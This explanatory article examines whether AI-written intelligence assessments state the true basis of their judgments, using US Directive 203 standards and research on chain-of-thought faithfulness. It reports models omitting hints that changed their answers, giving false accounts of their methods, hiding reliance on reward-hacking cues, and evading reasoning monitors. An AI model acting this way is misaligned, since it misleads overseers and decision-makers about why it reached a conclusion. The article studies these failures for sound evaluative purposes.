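# Unfaithful stated reasoning in AI-generated analytic assessments

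## What is an analytic assessment, and how far does AI now write them?

An analytic assessment is a document in which an intelligence service gives its judgment, and the reasons for it, on a question that matters to a government, such as whether a neighboring state is preparing for war. Intelligence officers call it a "finished" product to distinguish it from raw material such as an agent's account of a meeting, an intercepted phone call, or a satellite photograph. Intelligence services have begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help write assessments. Experiments have found that the reasons these models give for an answer often omit whatever changed the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly reports the factors that produced the output, and an assessment can read as careful argument without being faithful.

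Readers of assessments cannot observe the subject for themselves. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot walk around an enemy's missile. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an essay that the CIA published under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to gather information and make sense of it for them. In the United States, the readers range from the president, who receives a daily brief, to commanders in the field. Few of them see the underlying reports in full. When a judgment surprises them, they have little besides the written justification (the reasons the assessment gives for the judgment) to help them decide how much to rely on it.

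### From the Iraq estimate to Directive 203

A flawed assessment of Iraq's weapons strongly influenced the rules that now govern American intelligence assessments. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint product, which judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States invaded in March 2003, and inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's key judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it.

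Besides being wrong, the committee said, analysts had not explained to policymakers how uncertain their judgments were, and had based new judgments on older ones without carrying the older doubts forward. A presidential commission added in March 2005 that the judgment on biological weapons relied almost entirely on one human source, an Iraqi code-named Curveball, and that the estimate had not made this clear.

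By then Congress had passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, in response to both the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and made the Director's office (ODNI) responsible for the quality of finished analysis. The first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in June 2007. James Clapper, as Director, signed its replacement, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), in January 2015. It has since received only technical amendments, on matters such as annual training.

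The directive sets five analytic standards for every finished product. Analysts must be objective, which includes being aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, using techniques that expose bias, and considering contrary information. Their judgments must be independent of political considerations, including anyone's policy preferences. The work must be timely enough for the reader to act on it, and it must draw on all available sources. Each product must also meet nine analytic tradecraft standards, which mostly concern what the product contains, whereas the objectivity standard concerns how the analyst thinks.

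### The nine tradecraft standards

Six of the nine require analysts to report something about their reasoning. For example, suppose an analyst judges that a government will probably devalue its currency before the end of the year.

Under Standard 1, the analyst should identify the sources behind the judgment and describe whatever affects their quality, such as the age of the information, the source's access, any motive to mislead, and whether an adversary might have planted the material. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the whole source base that explains which sources matter most to the key judgments. For the devaluation, the reader might learn that the judgment rests mainly on a remark by a central bank official and secondarily on published figures for currency reserves. An assessment that named the reserve figures as the main source when the judgment rested mainly on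 the remark would break this standard, but a reader could not tell from the text.

Standard 2 concerns uncertainty and separates two things that people conflate in everyday speech. One is likelihood, the chance that the event will happen. The directive prescribes two interchangeable sets of fixed terms for expressing it.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
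| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

"Probably" therefore means a 55 to 80 percent chance that the devaluation will happen. The scale excludes 0 and 100 percent. Analysts who mix terms from the two sets must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

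The other quantity is the confidence level, which expresses how solid the analyst thinks the basis for the judgment is. It can reflect the amount and quality of the source material, the logic of the argument and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Confidence is separate from likelihood, so someone who has examined a fair coin can have high confidence that the odds of heads are even. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It also requires analysts to explain the causes of the uncertainty, such as thin or aging information, and how far the judgment depends on assumptions.

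Standard 3 requires analysts to distinguish among what the sources reported, what the analyst assumed and what the analyst concluded. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it bridges a key gap in the information or when the whole argument depends on it, and should explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption proves wrong. The devaluation judgment, for example, might depend on the assumption that the present finance minister stays in office. Where appropriate, the product should also list indicators, which are developments that would change the judgment if detected, such as a large foreign loan.

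An assumption is a linchpin if the analyst would have reached a different conclusion without it. An assessment can wrongly call an assumption a linchpin even when the assumption is true and the argument based on it is sound.

Standard 4 requires an analysis of alternatives, which covers other plausible hypotheses and their likelihood, underlying assumptions or implications for US interests. One alternative might be that the government imposes controls on moving money abroad and leaves the exchange rate alone. The directive gives this analysis most weight when uncertainty is high, the matter is complex, or an unlikely event would have large effects.

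Standard 6, on argument, requires an assessment to state its main message first, so the reader sees the conclusion before the reasons, whatever order the analyst reached them in. Relevant intelligence and coherent reasoning must support every judgment, and the assessment must acknowledge significant information on both sides. Standard 7 requires the analyst to say whether a major judgment matches earlier published analysis, departs from it, or is the first on its topic. If last quarter's assessment called devaluation unlikely and the judgment has since changed, the new assessment must explain, without boilerplate, what new information or different reasoning led to the change.

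The remaining three standards have less to do with reasoning. Standard 5 requires relevance to the customer and attention to implications. Standard 8 requires the most accurate judgment the information allows, and says analysts should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Standard 9 requires visuals such as maps and charts where they help.

Agencies withdraw products over these rules. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised because they fell short of tradecraft standards and of political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds of reports from the past decade.

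Clapper's office wrote the 2015 text with human analysts in mind. It does not mention AI, and neither do the technical amendments made since.

### Language models, chains of thought and written justifications

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It calculates these probabilities using a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers first train the model by adjusting the weights over an enormous body of text until it predicts the next token well. Further training favors outputs that people or automatic graders score highly, such as helpful replies and correct solutions. No programmer writes the rules that the weights embody, and nobody can simply read the weights to find out why the model gave a particular answer.

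Many current models write out working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because each new token depends on all the text before it. For example, a model that has written out the intermediate steps of a sum can use them when it reaches the total. But the model generates the chain of thought token by token, just as it generates the answer, and the text does not record the arithmetic done with the model's weights to produce each token. Developers often hide the chain of thought from users or show only a summary.

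The written justification is also distinct from the chain of thought. An AI analyst is a language model that drafts or writes an assessment, alone or as part of a larger system. Its chain of thought on the devaluation question might run to many pages, try out and drop two hypotheses, and dwell on how the requester worded the question, while the finished assessment might contain four paragraphs on reserves and the finance minister. The policymaker reads those paragraphs, and the tradecraft standards apply to them rather than to the chain of thought. If one model searches the files, another drafts and a third edits, there are several chains of thought, and the policymaker may see none of them.

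Human analysts also leave much of their thinking out of the finished product, though a reader with doubts can at least ask them about it. A model will answer such questions too, but its answer is newly generated text that may not reflect what happened during the drafting.

### What AI writes now

Until recently, AI had little part in writing analytic assessments. In 2024, managers of analysis had banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow jobs such as summarizing documents, according to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank on technology and national security, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Some managers doubted that the tools added anything to what trained experts could do. Adoption was faster for work on public material. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarize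 large volumes of open-source data and gives analysts a chatbot for asking questions about it, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said at an SCSP event in Washington that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

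Accounts differ on how much of that report a machine produced. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was written with no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico story, calls it fully autonomous. SCSP, which hosted the event, calls the report only "AI-assisted" in its summary of the day, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. None of these accounts gives the report's subject or says who checked it before it went out.

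The type of report is also in some doubt. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who attended, links it to the Directorate of Operations, the arm of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. Reports from that directorate typically pass on what a source said and leave the judging to analysts elsewhere. The link is thin evidence because it comes from one enthusiastic blog post and no other account repeats it. Still, nothing in the rest of the coverage establishes that the document was a finished assessment containing analytic judgments. The disclosure supports the claim that a machine has generated an intelligence report for the CIA, but it does not show that the agency has sent policymakers an assessment that no human wrote.

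The CIA's plans do extend to assessments. According to Semafor's account of the speech, the agency will build AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis said that the tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts," but that they would help draft key judgments, edit prose for clarity and check drafts against tradecraft standards. It is hard to help draft key judgments without doing some of the thinking, because a key judgment is the conclusion of an assessment, and whoever drafts one has to choose between "likely" and "very likely" and decide which reasons to give for it. The same family of tools would also help check whether the draft contains the explanations the directive requires. Ellis added that the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents.

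Less public information is available about other services. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in some form in 2024, according to Semafor. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that on December 5, 2026, MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, called the service an early adopter and urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions. The CBS report contains nothing about machines drafting assessments. MI6 mainly collects intelligence, and other British bodies write most of the government's finished assessments.

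American officials give similar assurances that people will stay involved. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that humans would remain "looped into the process," and The Decoder reported that Ellis stressed they would keep making the important decisions. Ratcliffe told an industry audience in June 2026 that "only people can decide which path to follow." In the same speech, published as CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he rejected waiting for a risk-free approach to new technology and promised to experiment and correct course. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive who spoke at the SCSP summit, was more specific about where human review belongs, saying that analysts should experiment widely but policymakers should not see unrefined output.

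The value of such a checkpoint depends on what the reviewer does. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, warns that an analyst who is short of time or overloaded with work may accept AI-generated content uncritically. The analyst's role then shifts from interpreting the evidence to judging a machine's interpretation of it. The analyst could go back to the cables and rebuild the argument from the beginning, but that would use up most of the time the tool had saved. It is quicker to read the draft's written justification and check whether it holds up, but that works only if the justification gives the actual basis for the judgment.

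## When is a written justification the real basis of a judgment?

Suppose two analysts read the same file, and both write that the government will probably devalue its currency because its reserves have fallen for six months. The first analyst reached that judgment by studying the reserves. The second got it from a former boss, who expected every government in the region to devalue eventually, and only afterwards looked for reserve figures to support it. Their written justifications can be identical, but only the first analyst has reported the real basis of the judgment.

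Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person actually holds it, and they disagree about what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes causal theories, on which a belief rests on a reason only if the reason caused the belief in an appropriate way. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional alternative, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing that reason. Both ideas can be applied to a language model, whether or not it has beliefs, by asking what caused its output and what change in the input would have changed that output.

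Computer scientists study these questions under the name "faithfulness." In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argued that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because the raters can't see how the model works and wouldn't need the explanation if they could.

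Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

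Faithfulness also differs from accuracy and from sound logic.

| Property | What it requires | How the devaluation assessment could lack it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausibility | Readers find the justification convincing | It cites the reserve figures but never explains why they matter |
| Accuracy | The judgment is right | Devaluation was never likely |
| Sound logic | The stated reasons support the judgment | It treats rising reserves as a sign of devaluation |
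| Faithfulness | The stated reasons produced the judgment | A central banker's remark produced the judgment, and the text credits the reserves |

An assessment can have the first three properties and lack the fourth. A careful reader would find nothing wrong with it.

### Four conditions

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026, revised in November 2026), gives the fullest recent definition of a faithful explanation. On their account, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. It can be simplified, and need not list every calculation, as long as it does both. The paper breaks this definition into four conditions.

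- **Causal relevance.** Each stated step must matter to the conclusion. One test is to replace a step with its opposite. If the AI analyst would still write "probably" after "reserves are falling" became "reserves are rising," the reserves did no work.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion must come from the stated reasoning, and not from something else while a respectable argument runs alongside. Barez and colleagues give the example of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimeters, whose perimeter is 30. If the prompt includes a false line giving the sum as 32, a model may write out all the correct steps, finish with 32 and never mention the line it copied.
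- **Completeness.** The explanation must disclose every critical cause. An assessment that credits the reserves, which counted a little, and leaves out the remark, which counted a lot, fails here even though everything it states is true.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning must meet the accepted standards of its field, such as logic or law.

A justification does not have to be sound to be faithful, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Suppose an AI analyst wrote that devaluation was likely because the last two finance ministers from the same province had devalued. If that was the basis for its judgment, the justification is faithful even though the argument is poor.

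Barez and colleagues partly accept this. They write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since the model can itself reason incorrectly, but a few lines later they call all four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, defined a faithful explanation as both procedurally correct and accurate about the model's decision process. The 2026 summary of that definition omits procedural correctness.

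A test of faithfulness should not require the reasoning to be sound, which is better judged separately. Reviewers most need a faithful account when the reasoning is bad, because it lets them see the mistake and reject the judgment. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argued that researchers should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones.

They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from what the model did. In practice, an agency has to decide whether a justification is faithful enough for how readers will use it.

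### Measuring influence and disclosure

Two quantities make the idea measurable. Let J be a judgment, such as "the government will probably devalue," and let F be a factor that might influence it, such as the central banker's remark. The effect of the factor is

effect(F) = P(J | F) − P(J | no F)

Here P(J | F) is the probability that the AI analyst reaches the judgment when the file contains the remark, and P(J | no F) is the probability when the same file lacks the remark. They are probabilities because a model usually generates text partly at random, so the same file can lead to different judgments on different runs. An effect near 0 means the remark made little difference. An effect near 1 means the judgment almost always appears with the remark and almost never without it.

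The second quantity is the disclosure rate:

disclosure rate(F) = N(F changed the judgment, and the justification names F as a reason) ÷ N(F changed the judgment)

N is the number of cases. The disclosure rate excludes cases where the factor made no difference, because a justification need not include a factor that had no effect.

A written justification can omit a factor that strongly affected the judgment, as an example in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the younger candidate, a 26-year-old woman, in 74 percent of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, in 30 percent, so being a woman raised that candidate's chances by 44 percentage points. The model's explanations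 included traits, skills and age, but never gender.

A high disclosure rate is weaker evidence than a low one, because an AI analyst could score perfectly by naming everything in the file as a reason, without showing which sources mattered most. Matton and colleagues address this by measuring how far each factor in a question shifts the model's answers and counting how often the explanations cite it. They then calculate the correlation between the two across all the factors, so a model gets no credit for citing everything equally. On medical questions, they also found explanations that made false claims about which evidence had influenced the answer.

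If two independent sources are each enough to support a judgment, removing only one won't change it, so neither will appear to have an effect. An agency would have to remove both to see that the judgment rested on them.

Some researchers doubt that tests of this kind measure faithfulness at all. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests look only at a model's outputs, so they check whether those outputs are consistent with one another rather than whether an explanation matches the model's internal process. Different tests can also disagree, which is why a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. This doubt matters less for intelligence work, because an agency mostly needs to know which inputs affected the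 judgment, and outputs can show that.

### From computation to chain of thought to justification

A model's reason for a judgment can be lost or altered when its computation produces a chain of thought, or when it turns that chain of thought into a written justification.

Some computation leaves no readable trace in the chain of thought. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes experiments that insert the same string of irrelevant tokens into every prompt. The string can still improve a model's answers because the model performs extra computation while processing it, and a reader can't tell from the string what that computation was.

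A written justification can also describe a method that the model did not use. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

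*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens in a chain of thought are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but not a faithful explanation of the computation behind it. On hard problems, a model may be unable to reach the answer without them. Weighing forty conflicting reports may well be such a problem, but a familiar question about a much-discussed government may not be, since the model could settle on an answer before writing anything.

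*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) directly compares models' chains of thought with their final text. Young gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice exam questions with a misleading hint added, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and examined the 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. A program searched the chain of thought and the visible answer in each response for words connected with the hint.

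| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

The gap between the chain of thought and the answer varied widely across models. Using the same kind of word count, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates of 99.3 percent in the chain of thought and 79.9 percent in the answer for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0 percent and zero.

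These percentages are rough. The search terms included common words such as "source," "pattern" and "evaluation," which can appear by chance in a chain of thought thousands of tokens long. Some of the wrong answers may also have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. The rates for assessments could be quite different, because an assessment has to give reasons, while an answer to an exam question can be very short. Still, chance matches cannot easily explain why some models repeated most of these mentions in their answers and others repeated none. Researchers also dispute how much an omission proves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that a hint can act through the chain of thought without appearing in it.

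Reasons can change again when the assessment is written. An editor, human or machine, may cut a reason to save space or add one that sounds better, and the writer has to fit the text to the tradecraft standards. Access to the chain of thought would help a reviewer catch these changes, but it would not show what the chain of thought had already left out of the model's computation.

AI researchers often treat the chain of thought as a record of the computation. To estimate how often, Barez and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o read excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, dated from April 30, 2024 to June 5, 2025, and sort the papers into five levels. It placed 18.6 percent at a level where part of the paper's method depends on chains of thought being true accounts of the computation, and another 3.1 percent at a level where a claim about safety or readiness for use depends on the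 same assumption, for a total of 21.7 percent.

The 21.7 percent figure is probably too high. When a human labeled 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the two sets of labels were within one level of each other on 80 papers. But GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the human placed lower, mostly because they used chains of thought in their methods without claiming that these explained anything. GPT-4o would put about 22 papers from a typical sample of 100 in those levels, so the human may have rejected nearly half. Even half of 21.7 percent would be a lot of papers resting on an unchecked assumption.

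### Does the origin of an argument matter?

One could object that this shouldn't trouble a policymaker, because an assessment is an argument, and readers can check it without knowing where it came from. A mathematical proof is valid whatever gave its author the idea. Similarly, if falling reserves do make devaluation likely, it hardly matters whether the reserves or a stray remark prompted the judgment.

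*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defends a general version of this view. Fok and Weld argue that when people make decisions with AI advice, the faithfulness of an explanation is "largely irrelevant," and an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. In their main example, an AI system claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Anyone can check the claim by following the path, regardless of how the system found it. Fok and Weld also tabulated 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In only five did explanations clearly help people and AI together do better than either alone, and in all five the explanation let the person check the answer.

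Standard 6 requires the reasons to support the judgment, but they can come after it. A good argument written afterward is still a good argument, and it leaves an agency better off than a bare conclusion would. Barez and colleagues describe a medical case in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it from the textbook. The doctor can still use that explanation to check the diagnosis, but it could also hide a systematic error in how the model diagnoses patients.

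A forecast of devaluation is harder to check than a maze, and Fok and Weld accept that most tasks do not allow easy checking. The policymaker usually has not seen the underlying reports, and the outcome is not yet known. So the policymaker relies partly on the fact that a competent writer was able to make a good case. That is weak evidence if the writer could have made an equally good case for the opposite judgment. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, models that researchers had nudged toward wrong answers wrote detailed reasoning in support of them.

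The indicators and linchpin assumptions that ODNI asks for under Standard 3 are claims about what the judgment depends on, as well as arguments about the world. A reader who acts on them needs them to reflect the judgment's real basis.

An assessment might list a large foreign loan as an indicator that would make devaluation less likely. That may be true of the economy however the AI analyst reached its judgment, and to that extent the objection holds. But a finance ministry that reads the assessment will also expect the service to revise its judgment if the loan arrives. If the judgment really came from the central banker's remark, the loan could arrive and the AI analyst could still write in the next draft that the country will "probably" devalue.

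Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, treated explanations as claims of this kind, about which changes to a prompt would change a model's behavior, and tested them by making those changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b," the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the other explanations were probably partly wrong or missed important causes, even though they often read convincingly and came from a separate model that had run 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior. An AI analyst that lists indicators without running experiments deserves less trust than that model.

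The same problem arises when an assumption or a source fails. Suppose the service learns that an adversary planted the central banker's remark. It then has to find every judgment that relied on the remark, as American agencies had to do with Curveball's reporting. If the assessment names the reserve figures as its main source, nobody will think to reopen it. The case from the reserves may still stand, as a defender of the argument view could answer, but perhaps the reserves alone would justify only "roughly even odds," and the remark raised the judgment to "probably." The reader cannot tell this from the text. Conversely, if the assessment calls the finance minister's survival in office a linchpin assumption when it played no part in the judgment, readers will discard the judgment if the minister resigns.

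Readers also use a justification to decide how far to trust the same system on the next question. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and allow that faithful explanations may help people predict how well a system will generalize.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help predict its answers to similar questions. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and collected an explanation with each answer. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how the first model would answer a similar case with one or two details changed. Depending on the model, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and a perfect score. A model's own explanations also helped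 more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. A model's stated reasons therefore contain information about how it decides, at least on short questions with two possible answers.

They can also mislead. For 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma where staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

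## How often do models leave out what changed their answers?

GPT-5.2's choice between the men and the women shows that a stated reason can be wrong, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. Counting such cases is hard because true and false explanations can read equally well, so researchers usually supply the cause themselves by adding something to the prompt that should make no difference. They then find the answers it changed and check whether the explanations mention it.

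In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention what changed their answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked the option in that position, and their explanations never mentioned the ordering. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent, and the models still argued in detail for the wrong answers.

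Both models are now very old, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length before answering. A person could also fall into a habit of answering B without noticing it. Later experiments used newer models and stated the cue explicitly.

### The hint experiment

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a four-step hint experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. The questions came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

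1. The researchers ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint as something the model used. That share is the disclosure rate.

Suppose a model answers A to a question about a drug. The researchers add a line saying a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and the model now answers C after several paragraphs on how the drug binds to its receptor. If those paragraphs don't mention the professor, the case counts as a failure to disclose. The professor's opinion might be a good reason to choose C, but the test only measures whether the model reports it.

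Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in about 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. Some later papers, including *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), put the result well below 20 percent, which cannot be the average for either model. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions.

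Chen and colleagues also tested whether further training would increase disclosure. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome, so an honest chain of thought received no direct reward. Disclosure improved at first but soon leveled off.

*Lie to Me* also examined reward hacking, where a model learns to collect the reward through a flaw in the task instead of doing the task. As training made the models rely more on hints that let them do this, the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hints stayed below 2 percent. Nobody had trained the models to get past a monitor reading their reasoning, so a penalty for disclosure cannot explain why they left the hints out. A developer who trains a model to make more accurate forecasts for an agency should therefore not expect its justifications to become truthful as well.

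### Which hints do models disclose?

*Lie to Me* repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download), using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and the same six types of hint. The five types that added text together changed 10,276 answers. The sixth moved the target option to first place, and the study left it out of the comparison because it changed only 186 answers.

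The study measured disclosure in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. In the other, a search for telltale phrases such as "expert believes" counted any match as disclosure, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Disclosure, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, phrase search and panel |
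| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favored this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag listed this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

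Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints applied social pressure, and most often when they suggested cheating. Young had expected models to be least open about the data tag and the grader. One possible reason for the result is that developers train models to flag misconduct, so models may be more likely to mention a stolen answer key than deference to a professor, which breaks no rule.

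As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the overall rate was 69.7 percent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. The rate was 56.3 percent for QwQ-32B and 81.0 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, although the two models have the same number of weights.

These rates are far higher than those Chen and colleagues found. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39 percent in theirs and 74.8 percent in *Lie to Me*. A third study, by Chua and Evans, found a rate of 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same reasoning training. *Lie to Me* used blunter hints than Chen and colleagues did, and its judge may have accepted looser mentions. The two studies may also have used different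 versions of DeepSeek-R1.

The row for the professor shows how much the disclosure rate depends on the definition of disclosure. Nearly all of those chains of thought mention the professor, or something close enough to satisfy the phrase search and the panel, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. An assessment could likewise mention the central banker's remark in a background paragraph but attribute its judgment to the reserves. That assessment would pass a count of mentions even though it misstated which source mattered most.

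Mehta (2026) reports a much lower figure in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*. In December 2025, Mehta gave 11 models MMLU questions with misleading hints, and the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 ordinary trials. This figure covers all of those trials, including ones where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so it doesn't measure how often models disclose a hint that changed their answer.

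Mehta's outcome counts allow a rough correction. Across the ordinary trials and a second set where the prompt warned the model that researchers were monitoring its reasoning, 3,008 responses did not mention the hint. Only 382 of these, about 13 percent, gave the hinted answer. In most of the others, the hint had no influence for the model to report.

When Mehta asked the models afterward whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4 percent of the ordinary trials. The question itself suggests that there was a hint, and a model rereading the prompt could find it then, so Mehta goes too far in taking the answers as evidence that the models deliberately left the hints out. Mehta accepts that the wording of the question may have inflated the figure.

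### Newer models

It has become harder for outsiders to measure how often the strongest models disclose what changed their answers. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers more than 20 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. Those two and all the GPT and Gemini models tested show only a summary of their chain of thought. A summary could omit a mention of the hint or make a passing mention look important, so disclosure rates based on summaries are not comparable with the older rates.

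The post's clearest result is that models disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones. This may partly be an artifact, since a model that gives the right answer might not have needed the hint. But *Lie to Me* describes a study by Cornish and Rogers that found an even larger gap. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. Most hint experiments use incorrect hints because their influence is easier to prove, so the disclosure rates they report may be higher than the rates for correct hints.

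OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the company's safety tests, includes a related measure called monitorability, the extent to which the chain of thought contains information that would reveal the model's misbehavior. The card reports lower monitorability than for earlier models, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra-class models could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding so far comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try.

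A model could leave plenty of evidence of a forbidden action in its chain of thought and still omit an ordinary influence on a forecast, so monitorability does not measure how often models disclose what changed their answers. Still, the decline in monitorability is a reason not to assume that newer models will explain their answers better.

### Contradictory answers without planted hints

All these experiments insert an artificial cue, so they don't show whether models also give misleading reasons without one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ordinary factual questions in reversed pairs, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

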